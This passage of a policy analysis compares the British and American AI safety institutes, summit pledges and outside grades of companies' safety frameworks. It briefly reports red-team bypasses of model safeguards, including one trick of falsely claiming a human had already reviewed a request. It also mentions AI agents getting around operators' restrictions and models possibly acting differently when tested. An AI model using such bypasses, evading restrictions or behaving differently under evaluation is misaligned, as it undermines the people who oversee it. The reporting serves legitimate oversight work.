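| Annual budget | £66 million in 2026 | About $15 million in 2026; $27 million requested for 2027 |
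| Pay | Up to £145,000 in May 2026, excluding senior leaders | About $195,000 at the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025 |

The British government hired AI experts quickly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had one AI researcher when Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the institute, joined the government in June 2023, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Within a year, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Some took large pay cuts. The Star describes staff who turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty" in government.

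CAISI probably has a few dozen staff. Transformer writes that the center has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models. But the administration has made it harder to keep such people. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because Burns had worked at Anthropic. Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic stock to take the job.

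Officials and researchers in both countries have said that governments need more experts. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, found in 2026 that American policymakers seldom get briefings on advanced AI "due to a lack of expert capacity". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute but warned that the government cannot manage AI safety unless it can "assemble the right skills to do the job".

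In CAISI's case, the shortage is partly a choice. NIST's main research account receives about $1.1 billion a year, and NIST's leaders can move roughly 70 percent of that between projects, according to IFP. Moving 1 percent of the account to CAISI would raise its budget from about $15 million to about $26 million.

More money would not necessarily produce reviews of frameworks. IFP estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. That includes $24.6 million to develop tests and standards, $13.7 million to run tests and follow progress in AI, and $10.2 million to share findings and work with industry and other countries. Judging frameworks is not among the tasks in the estimate.

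Some members of Congress have proposed changing the center's powers as well as its budget. According to Congress.wiki's summary, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026 would establish the center in law and make it easier to hire experts, but most of the activities would remain voluntary. A draft of another bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million for CAISI and have it license independent auditors, which the largest companies would have to use. Transformer notes that companies could still ignore the auditors' recommendations.

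### How the institutes used their experts

Both institutes put most of their effort into testing models. The British one tested 16 in its first year, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026. The institutes published results for only some of these tests. Ilott and Leung said the British institute could not release everything because some of the material was sensitive.

The UK institute's main publication on safety frameworks is its 2025 overview of practices, which does not judge any company. Neither institute mentions assessments of individual companies' frameworks when describing its work. They may have done some privately, but such assessments are clearly not a large part of either institute's work.

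Newer projects follow the same pattern. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in certain areas. In November NIST asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), its draft guidance on measuring how much AI systems improve what people can do.

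The difference in staff was visible in the testing. Transformer looked at the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately. Neither institute had the job of reviewing frameworks, and there the UK institute's having three times the staff made no visible difference.

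### The case for testing models first

Safety institutes have good reason to spend their time on models. A reader can check whether a framework's promises sound sensible, but someone has to attack a company's safeguards to find out whether they work. OpenAI, for example, promises safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability. In the spring of 2026, the UK institute's attack team got around the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. By then the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, The Star reports.

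Testing can also improve safety even if the institute has no legal powers. The institute tells companies what flaws it has found, they try to fix them, and the institute can attack the new version. SecureWorld reports that CAISI's work with Anthropic also revealed tricks for getting past the company's safeguards, such as claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, and that Anthropic then fixed the weaknesses. A published criticism of a framework might lead to a better framework, but the company could just as easily ignore it.

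Governments also have an advantage over outsiders in testing models, but not in reading frameworks. Officials argued in the institute's founding document that only governments can test for some national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. A government scientist may know which step in making a biological weapon is hardest, and can check whether a model helps with it. Anyone can download a framework, and if academics and nonprofits can review it, it makes sense for a government to do the testing that they can't.

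Testing also lets a government check the company test results that the frameworks depend on. If a company's own tests are too easy, it may not notice that a model has crossed a threshold, even though it has followed its framework fully. A government that tests the same model might catch the mistake. When the institute started, officials pointed out that most tests took place inside the companies and that nobody outside could verify the results.

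Finally, ministers can use test results. In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators had intended, Narayan (2026) reported the institute's findings on cyber capabilities to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update*. The length of the tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were improving even faster. A minister can report such a finding without taking a position on any company, but would have to say what the government planned to do if the institute found that one company's framework was too weak.

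The institute chose to focus on testing at least partly because its leaders believed in this approach. Ilott and Leung wrote, "Let's introduce empiricism into debates about AI safety," and described building the tests as thousands of hours of work.

But testing leaves out much of what companies promise. A test of a model can't show whether the company would halt development, who inside it may use the model before release, or how well it protects the model's weights. Several incidents that Narayan described involved agents getting around restrictions while working on a task. To learn whether a company had planned for that, an official would have to ask about its rules for containing models as well as any one model's abilities. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted weak controls on training, containment and internal use among the ten gaps it identified.

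Test results would also be less reliable if models changed their behavior when they recognized that they are being tested, and the institute studies whether they do. Officials wrote in the institute's founding document that "System evaluations alone are not sufficient" for safe development, and that tests might not establish the full extent of a model's abilities or prove that safeguards work.

A preference for testing also can't explain why the institute did so little with individual frameworks, because reviewing them would have cost little. If a specialist needed two weeks for each of the dozen published frameworks, the work would take 24 weeks. Even at a salary of £145,000 a year, that would cost about £67,000, or 0.1 percent of the institute's annual budget. Checking whether companies had kept their promises would cost far more, but a first set of reviews of the frameworks' adequacy would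 hardly have slowed the testing.

The institute publishes unflattering findings about companies' models, and the companies continue to cooperate. It may still have worried that publicly criticizing their frameworks would lead them to withdraw access to the models, since that access depends on their goodwill. A critical review of a framework would have differed from those findings mainly by challenging a company's judgment about how much risk to accept.

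### Comparing mandates and expertise

The UK institute's record suggests that a lack of experts was not the main obstacle. The institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its money, and it employs people who know frameworks well enough to advise companies on writing them. Yet it did not publish verdicts on individual companies either. In three years, the British government went from one AI researcher in the department to more than 100 technical staff at the institute, but this growth did not lead to public reviews.

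Officials still need expertise to carry out a serious adequacy review. In the summer of 2023, a British official who wanted such a review would have had almost nobody to ask, and some countries may still be in that position. Australia announced a safety institute in November 2025 with $30 million over four years. Chaney (2026) argues in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* that this is far too little. The UK institute receives 16 times as much. A lack of experts can therefore explain why some governments stayed silent, and why Britain did at first, but not why Britain stayed silent later.

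The mandate explanation fits both institutes better, although "mandate" can mean either the power to demand information or an instruction to judge frameworks. An adherence review would usually need that power, while an adequacy review of a public text would have needed only the instruction. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much an outsider can do without legal powers. But METR chooses its own projects, while the institutes answer to ministers or, in the United States, to the Commerce Department.

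Those ministers could have given the institute the job at any time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that even helping private testing firms become trusted providers would take the institute beyond its current role and need "a conscious political decision to widen its mandate". Judging the policies of the companies that supply its models would surely be a bigger step. The narrow mandate explains why the institute's staff did not take that step on their own, but not why the government never asked them to.

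## Summit texts and ministers' statements

British and American ministers never gave their safety institutes the job of judging companies' frameworks. They may have wanted as many companies and countries as possible to join the AI summits, and expected criticism to drive some away. Or they may have been wary of vouching for a company's plans, or wanted to leave the industry alone. Summit texts and ministers' statements bear on all three motives but mostly show what politicians wanted credit for. None mentions a decision not to review the frameworks, so the motives have to be inferred.

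### Sixteen signatures in Seoul

The 16 companies that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments came from six countries. Digital Watch's *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI* (2024) and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* name most of them. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Two came from South Korea (Naver and Samsung) and two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). The other three were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China.

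The hosts presented the range of companies that signed as the achievement. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called it a "world first" that "so many leading AI companies from so many different parts of the globe" had agreed to the same commitments. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* likewise emphasised the number of countries, announcing that 27 nations would work together on severe risks.

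Those nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including a common view of when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. Officials could have used these thresholds as the standard for an adequacy review. According to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company had to release the details of its own thresholds before the summit in France. The governments had no deadline and promised only to work on theirs over the coming months. More than two years later, a House of Commons committee still listed the lack of risk thresholds among the gaps in British policy.

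A wish for broad participation could have kept a reviewer out of the text, but this is a guess about the negotiations. With a reviewer, Zhipu would have had to accept verdicts from British officials, and Google from South Korean ones. Any company that disliked the idea could have stayed away without legal penalty, leaving the hosts with fewer names to announce. Hosts of any summit celebrate who came, however, so Sunak would have made the same remark if nobody had thought of including a reviewer.

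The hosts may also have seen the signatures as a first step, with governments checking later what the companies had done. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the pledges but told reporters that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor.

### The Paris deadline

The obvious time to start checking was February 2025, when the frameworks were due. By then more companies had joined, bringing the total to 20, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The UK government updated its web page for the commitments on February 7, three days before the Paris summit opened. In its note on the change, it said that more organizations had signed, but not whether the earlier signatories had published anything.

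Outside government, the Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' promises, did check. It announced on February 19 that most of the original 16 companies had not fully met the pledge, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. Its test was stricter than checking whether a framework existed, since Meta had published one.

The number of companies that had published a framework by the deadline is harder to establish. Bengio and colleagues' list more than doubled during 2025, to 12 companies by November, so only about five had a framework in January, a month before the deadline. Even if all 12 had signed, eight of the 20 signatories were still missing from the list nine months after the deadline.

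Neither France nor the UK seems to have published its own count. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, cited the civil society tracker when it described the deadline in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. This is weak evidence that no official count was available.

The lack of a government count of which companies had published frameworks is more revealing than the lack of reviews, because counting only requires checking whether each framework exists. An official could have done it in an afternoon without technical training, legal powers or a standard of acceptable risk, however vague the frameworks were. Listing the companies that had published would not have endorsed any framework, and would not have harmed the companies beyond some embarrassment. Most of the proposed explanations for the lack of reviews therefore don't explain the lack of a count.

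Two explanations still hold. One is that nobody had the job of checking the companies' promises, which Britain and South Korea had collected but which came due when France was the host. The other is diplomacy, since a list of late companies would have embarrassed some of the guests. It might have embarrassed the hosts too, because Mistral is France's best-known AI developer. It is not known whether French officials considered this.

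The diplomatic explanation is less convincing for Britain, which refused to sign the leaders' declaration, the main text of the Paris summit. Twycross (2025), a junior minister, explained in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July that the government agreed with much of the declaration. However, it felt that the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security.

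The British government was willing to disagree with its French hosts and say publicly that their text was too vague. It did not criticize any company's framework in this way, although outsiders were making similar complaints about the frameworks. Perhaps annoying France was less risky for Britain than annoying Google or OpenAI, since France would remain an ally but the companies could stop sharing their models.

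### New pledges in Delhi

By the time India hosted the next summit in February 2026, governments were promoting different promises. TIME describes the summits as originally a place for governments to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. Delhi's main text was a declaration about sharing the benefits of AI, and its principles are voluntary. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected at least 70 signatories. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) reports that representatives of more than 90 countries and international organizations endorsed it.

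The companies separately signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes two core commitments. One is to improve understanding of how people use AI, so that governments can make better policy on matters such as jobs. The other is to test models in more languages and settings. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reports that the signatories included Indian developers such as Sarvam and Soket alongside the large international companies.

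Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw called the commitments a "significant outcome" of the summit and said they put India at the forefront of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance". Neither commitment concerns safety frameworks. The companies thus received official praise for new promises a year after the Paris deadline, though some had still not kept their earlier promise.

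Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, openly welcomed the change. After returning from Delhi, he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the talks at Bletchley had been "a very insular, elite conversation" among about 250 people. Delhi had drawn 250,000, including faith leaders. He thought it helpful that governments now talked less about abstract, long-term risks and more about harms people already experience, such as harms to children online.

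This is the most direct statement by a minister in favor of broad participation, and it also suggests a simpler reason for neglecting the frameworks. Companies wrote them to deal with severe risks from future models. A minister who was glad the conversation had moved on from those risks had little reason to ask which company had the best plan for handling them.

### The Manchester Compact

Within nine months the British government had become much more worried. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, promised that September to use Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of major economies to broker a global agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Britain's proposed role as that of an "honest broker".

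Burnham gave the details to a committee of senior MPs on November 30. He wants G20 members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- People can control AI systems, tell when something is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
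- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third principle comes close to a request for content-level review. Burnham told the MPs that the experts might work inside the AI companies, which would give them the inside information an adherence review needs. The AI Security Institute will also propose international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and these could help with adequacy reviews, depending on what they cover. But the government's specific offer to companies is to help with independent evaluation of their *models*, which the institute already does.

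At the same hearing, Liam Byrne, an MP whose committee had just published its own report on AI safety, pointed out that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. He asked Burnham whether companies would really go along with the four principles. According to the transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene. He did not say whether the redactions were acceptable.

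Burnham had reason to be tactful, because starting with criticism of one company's conduct might have made the others more guarded. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier and was about to speak to OpenAI's. He called Britain's part in the G20 a "convening role" and said the country had no monopoly on wisdom.

The search for an agreement also affects what Britain does at home. When MPs asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that countries should first agree on common principles, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He is aiming for a deal at the G20 summit in November 2027, but accepted that governments might need to start on safeguards sooner. There is no timetable for a British law. If ministers wait for the agreement before creating a reviewer, the most reluctant governments will influence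 when Britain gets one.

The United States is among the reluctant countries. A White House official said in September that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, reports that Britain also has to reconcile American reservations with Chinese ambitions, deal with warnings from technology companies, and settle disagreements within its own government. The headline's reference to a "coalition of the willing" suggests that Burnham may have to settle for fewer countries.

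Another voluntary text, the Dumfries House Principles, came out that same week. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed its ten statements about developing AI responsibly. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, traces the principles to a meeting that King Charles held in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that organizes conferences, drafted the text.

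Diplomacy is a good explanation for Burnham's caution in November 2026, but it explains the summer of 2025 less well, when ministers were just as careful about Google even though Britain was not about to host a summit. The summits may have reinforced ministers' caution, but it must have had another cause too.

### What an official verdict would cost

Ministers had reasons to avoid judging a framework whether or not a summit was coming. The table shows what could have happened if the British government had reviewed a company's framework in 2025 and published its conclusion.

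| Official position | If no serious accident follows | If a serious accident follows |
|---|---|---|
| "Adequate" | The company uses the verdict in its marketing. | The company cites the verdict in its defense, and the public asks why officials approved the plan. |
| "Inadequate" | The company complains of a false alarm and may stop cooperating. | The public asks why officials who saw the problem did not prevent the accident. |
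| No verdict | Few people notice. | Officials can say that the company was responsible for its own plan. |

Silence looks like the safest choice for a minister in every case. A negative verdict is particularly awkward for a government that cannot act on it. British officials could not have ordered a company to rewrite its framework, so if they had publicly called a plan too weak, the company could have carried on with it anyway.

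There is some evidence that companies would use official approval in this way. In its answer to the 60 lawmakers, Google DeepMind cited "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI", Fortune reports, although the institute's tests do not certify models as safe. If officials had reviewed its framework favorably, the company would surely have mentioned that too.

The disclaimers that the British institute and the OECD attach to their work also fit this explanation, but officials would write them whether they wanted to avoid sharing the blame or simply to be accurate. A few weeks of testing can't show that a model is safe, and the OECD doesn't check what companies tell it. The disclaimers show that officials did not want others to read approval into their work, but not that fear of giving approval kept them from reviewing frameworks.

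Ministers valued the cooperation that a negative verdict might have put at risk. In the Lords in July 2025, Viscount Colville asked whether Google's release of Gemini 2.5 without a safety card strengthened the case for a law on safety testing. Lord Vallance, the science minister, neither criticized nor defended Google in his reply, which Parallel Parliament records. He said the AI Security Institute was "busy working with companies around the world" and testing their models, and promised that the government would be "very vigilant".

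Other ministers gave similar answers. Westminster Brief reported that when an MP asked what contact the government had with AI companies, particularly Anthropic, the minister began by praising the institute as one of the few labs in the world to have engaged with all the leading developers. Asked whether to put the institute on a legal footing, Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that its access to unreleased models was "unparalleled globally", and that he saw no reason to change its design to improve that access.

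None of these ministers said criticism would endanger the institute's access. The institute has criticized the companies' safeguards for years without losing that access, so ministers may have had less to fear than the table implies.

Sunak celebrated the Seoul pledges, Vaishnaw celebrated the Delhi ones, and Feryal Clark welcomed Google's framework. Anyone who argues that governments did not want to endorse company texts also has to explain why these politicians were willing to praise them.

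The ministers were careful about what they approved of. Sunak and Vaishnaw praised companies for making promises, which the companies had done whether or not they later kept them. Even Clark praised only the topic of Google's work on deception and the company's plans to publish safety cases. If a Google model later deceived someone and caused serious harm, an official who had called the framework adequate would have been wrong, while Clark's statement would look unfortunate without being false.

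A narrower claim about reluctance to endorse is therefore plausible. Ministers readily praised companies in general terms but avoided specific judgments that later events could disprove. The institute did something similar when it briefed Burnham on the risks that November. In a letter that the government then published, it warned that AI capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Officials made this serious and uncertain judgment publicly, but in the passages that Burnham read to MPs, it concerned the whole field, so no company could cite it as official approval or feel singled out.

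### Leaving the industry free to build

The last of the three motives is the easiest to document, because governments openly stated that they wanted to help the AI industry grow. In March 2023 the British government published a policy paper on AI regulation. Viscount Camrose, then a junior minister, later conceded to Parliament that its tone had "stressed innovation perhaps at the expense of safety", though he maintained that its content had not. Soon after the Bletchley summit, Michelle Donelan told Parliament that there would be no AI bill in the coming session and that the government was instead investing more in AI safety than any other nation.

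In January 2025, the next government confirmed in a written answer to the UK Parliament (2025) that it would introduce binding requirements for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. These would build on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. By July, Twycross was promising legislation that would "minimise burden on businesses" and fit into a global approach to AI security. That month, Vallance told the Lords that it would be "very wrong to try to rush" a bill. Sixteen months later, Burnham wanted an international agreement first.

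The American position is blunter. The News International's *US pushes ‘hands-off’ AI regulation at G20 amid China rivalry* (2026) describes the approach the Trump administration planned to urge on other countries. Competition with China was also part of American diplomacy at the Delhi summit. Fortune reports that India joined Pax Silica on the sidelines, a US-led alliance that aims to secure computer chip supplies and counter Chinese AI efforts. American officials trying to build up their country's industry abroad have little to gain from publishing the weaknesses of its companies' safety plans.

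All this explains the lack of laws better than the lack of reviews. A company has to spend money to comply with a law, but it can ignore a critical report. The report might still hurt it indirectly, for example if customers became nervous or a foreign regulator used the findings. A government determined to protect its companies could object to that, but Britain publishes the flaws its institute finds in models, which could hurt the same companies in the same way.

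The timing also counts against this motive, at least in Britain, where the government became much more worried about AI between 2023 and 2026. According to Enikos, Burnham admitted that he had needed persuading before he gave AI its own cabinet minister. By November he was warning of "a dangerous tipping point", and the latest budget had put another £500 million into testing advanced AI and defending against cyberattacks. If British officials had kept quiet about frameworks mainly to spare the industry, they should have become more outspoken as ministers became more alarmed, but they still did not publish a review of any company's framework.

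The US institute began under President Biden, whose administration was more open to regulation than the Trump administration, but it does not seem to have published reviews of frameworks then. The Trump administration's dislike of regulation may be a good reason to expect none now, but it can't explain the apparent lack of reviews under Biden.

British ministers may also have had a commercial reason to avoid criticizing American companies, which produced most of the frameworks a British reviewer would have had to judge. At the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Lord Rook mentioned rumors that Britain's eagerness for a technology deal with the United States was making it less willing to work with other countries on AI. Narayan answered that the United States was a key ally but that he had also met ministers from India, Australia, France and Norway. Rook was asking about alliances, not frameworks,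 and Narayan gave no sign that the deal had affected what Britain says about companies.

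## What outside graders found in the frameworks

Several groups outside government have graded the companies' safety policies and published the results. They had no official mandate and were not hosting a summit, and most worked only from public documents. If they could reach firm verdicts, the documents were not too vague to evaluate. The size of their teams also gives some idea of how much expertise a government would have needed.

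### Six companies in less than a week

The first group used the British government's own list of 42 practices from October 2023. Fifteen researchers scored six of the seven companies against the list, leaving out Inflection. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge published the review, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues.

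A company got 2 points for meeting a practice, 1 for "maybe" meeting it and 0 for failing, so a perfect score was 84 points. Anthropic came first with 82 percent. Google DeepMind and Microsoft each got 75 percent, OpenAI 74, Amazon 58 and Meta 48.

These percentages are less exact than they look, because different results can produce the same score. Anthropic's 69 points could mean that it met 34 practices, possibly met one and failed seven, or that it met 27 and possibly met the other 15. The researchers wrote that no company was meeting more than 82 percent of the practices, but in the second case Anthropic would clearly have met only 64 percent. They published the whole spreadsheet, so readers can look up each score and try out their own.

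The review apparently took less than a week. The companies published their policies on a Friday, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* dates the review to before the Bletchley summit, which opened the following Wednesday. Reviewers scored six companies on 42 practices each, and at least two people checked each of the 252 scores. Split evenly among 15 people, that is about 34 checks each.

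Many of the faults the graders found were easy to spot. Google DeepMind and OpenAI lost points because they had not yet published their policies on capability scaling, and Microsoft lost points because it only referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy. Anthropic lost most of its points on data. It seems to have thought the government was asking about users' data, when the question was about training data in general. An official who noticed this could have asked Anthropic for a new answer before the summit.

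Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also found some vagueness in the government's list. All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", so the researchers suggested that officials had worded it too broadly.

This was a coverage check, and only partly a check of safety frameworks, because only Anthropic had published one. It shows that a government could have done a coverage check in the fall of 2023 with a small team and a spreadsheet, but it doesn't show whether the frameworks companies wrote later were clear enough for an adequacy review.

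### A rubric and 780 scores

In September 2024, GovAI researchers Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a way to do adequacy reviews. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete. The first is how likely the framework is to keep risk acceptably low if the company follows it. Others include whether the framework allows for uncertainty, how hard its promises are to keep, and whether outsiders can understand them.

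The rubric can be used in a survey of experts, in a Delphi study (where experts grade, discuss their reasons in a workshop and grade again), or in an audit with access to confidential information. The paper expresses hope that governments will be among the users. It argues that regulators may one day have to judge frameworks and will need time to learn how, so they might want to start practicing right away. Two months after the paper was published, GovAI and the British institute held their conference on frameworks, so the officials involved probably knew about the rubric. The only grades in the paper are made-up ones for five imaginary frameworks.

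Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded 12 safety frameworks from AI companies on 65 criteria. A framework got 0 percent on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 25 percent if it covered the subject partially with few details, and 100 percent if it met the highest possible standard. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the framework, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement. The frameworks totaled just over 100 pages, and the explanations ran to more than 100,000 words.

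The scores were low, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic got 34 percent, OpenAI got 33, and Cohere came last with 8. Each overall score is the average of four equally weighted parts. Anthropic got 26 percent for identifying risks, 21 for analyzing them, 41 for its safeguards and related measures, and 49 for governance.

SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best framework on every criterion. The answer was 54 percent, three times the median. Much of the gap is in governance, where companies could borrow from each other quite easily. G42, for example, scored 90 percent for setting up a management committee on AI risk, while nine of the others scored nothing. A government that wanted better frameworks could have sent each company a list of the things its competitors were already promising. (SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which finished third, as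 the study discloses.)

The main limitation is that, for most of the study, the researchers scored whether a framework contained a commitment and how specific it was, but not whether the commitment was any good. They point out that a company could score well for defining its thresholds even if it had set them too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

A few of the criteria go further, including one on whether the company has shown that its safeguards at each threshold would keep the remaining risk below the level it accepts. No company scored more than 50 percent on this criterion, and half scored 10 percent or less. An official could have published that finding without deciding how much risk is acceptable, because reaching it only requires noticing that the company has not made the argument.

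### What vague wording prevents

Vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept a promise. For example, Stelling and colleagues found that the February 2025 draft of xAI's framework committed the company to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. The August version changed this to "we may notify".

If xAI discovered such a case and told nobody, a reviewer who learned of it could say that xAI had broken the promise in its draft. The final version contains no such promise, so knowing what had happened inside the company would not let the reviewer say this.

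Wording such as "we may notify" is less of a problem for a reviewer judging whether a framework is adequate. The reviewer can mark the framework down because the phrase gives the public little assurance that anyone will find out. SaferAI did this with xAI, lowering its scores in several places where "would" had changed to "may". Under the GovAI rubric, a company can also lose marks for transparency if a commitment is unclear.

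Google DeepMind's framework changed in a similar way. In the second version, a safety case "will be updated" through further testing and new work on threats, but in the third, from September 2025, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company had also given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of AI substantially accelerating research, but the new version has only acceleration "from historical rates". Feryal Clark had praised the company's plans for safety cases two months earlier, and anyone in Clark's department who compared the two versions could have asked why the wording had become weaker.

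Some promises are clear enough but hard to check because they depend on facts about other companies that a reviewer lacks. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a particular threat. To decide whether Meta had crossed it, a reviewer would have to know what every competing model could do at the time. Anthropic's 2025 framework let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor had reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection.

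Other promises are quite precise. Anthropic got full marks for stating how often it would test its models, in terms of both time and computing power. Naver promised tests every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. An adherence reviewer with access to the companies' records could check whether they kept these promises.

The public can occasionally check a promise without any records. SaferAI notes that xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to share test results. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for cyber capabilities in xAI's draft framework. The following month, xAI published the final version without those thresholds.

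Vagueness therefore partly explains why governments rarely evaluated the frameworks' substance. Officials could not have reached firm verdicts on whether companies had kept some of their most important promises, including many about pausing development. But they could still have judged whether the promises were strong enough, or asked companies to make them clearer.

One could still defend the loose wording, because nobody knows yet which safeguards will work best on future models, and a company that commits too firmly may end up following a bad rule. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility can make sense if a framework is mainly a way for a company to learn how to manage risk, but it makes less sense if outsiders are supposed to hold the company to what it wrote. Officials who thought of frameworks as a way to learn would have had more reason to organize a conference, as the British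 government did, than to grade the frameworks.

### Why Anthropic scored both 82 and 34 percent

Anthropic got 82 percent from one group of researchers and 34 percent from another. The two groups measured different things, so the lower score doesn't mean that Anthropic's policies became worse.

In 2023 Anthropic got credit for everything it had told the government, including its answers on research and security. SaferAI looked only at the May 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy and ignored research papers and model cards. The 2023 graders were also more generous. If a company mentioned a practice with little detail, a grader in 2023 might have decided that the company "maybe" met the practice and given it half marks, while SaferAI would probably have given it 10 or 25 percent.

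The benchmarks differed even more. British officials collected practices just emerging in the AI industry, while SaferAI took its criteria from older high-risk industries, and its researchers call their benchmark "aspirational". Anthropic does better when measured against the best that AI companies currently promise, because its score of 34 percent is 63 percent of the 54 percent those promises would earn. On the letter scale from the 2023 review, 82 percent is a B, 63 percent is a D and 34 percent is an F.

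The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a third set of grades in its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Four of the indicators concern safety frameworks. The table shows the results for the six companies that appear in both earlier studies.

| Company | Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues: answers to the UK government | Stelling and colleagues: framework only | Future of Life Institute: grade for frameworks |
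|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 74% | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 75% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 58% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 48% | 21% | C- |

All three groups put Anthropic first, but they disagree about the middle of the ranking. Google DeepMind scored well above Meta in 2023 but slightly below it in SaferAI's study. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta makes more explicit commitments about modeling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind uses wording that leaves it more discretion. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, covers more than the frameworks and gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

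The agreement about Anthropic is weaker evidence than it looks. The Future of Life Institute grades frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI, so the two are not fully independent. The Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, and SaferAI's researchers discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, so neither set of results shows how often two experts reading the same clause separately would disagree.

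Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development. Governments had not addressed this, but the Future of Life Institute published the experts' views on it. According to the index, the experts thought these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes the decisions.

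The nonprofit is not neutral, though. It has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the experts share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Mistral, which got an F, told Axios that the index penalizes companies that let anyone download their models. Mistral's customers can adapt these models and add the safety controls they need. The company has not published a framework, so it would have scored badly on the framework section anyway.

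Mistral's complaint still raises a problem for anyone who grades AI companies. Meta came last in 2023 largely because it scored poorly on protecting model weights and preventing misuse, and it was giving its models' weights away. Whether a company should lose points for that depends on how the benefits of open models compare with the risk of misuse. The researchers could follow the government's list, but a government has to defend its choice to companies and voters.

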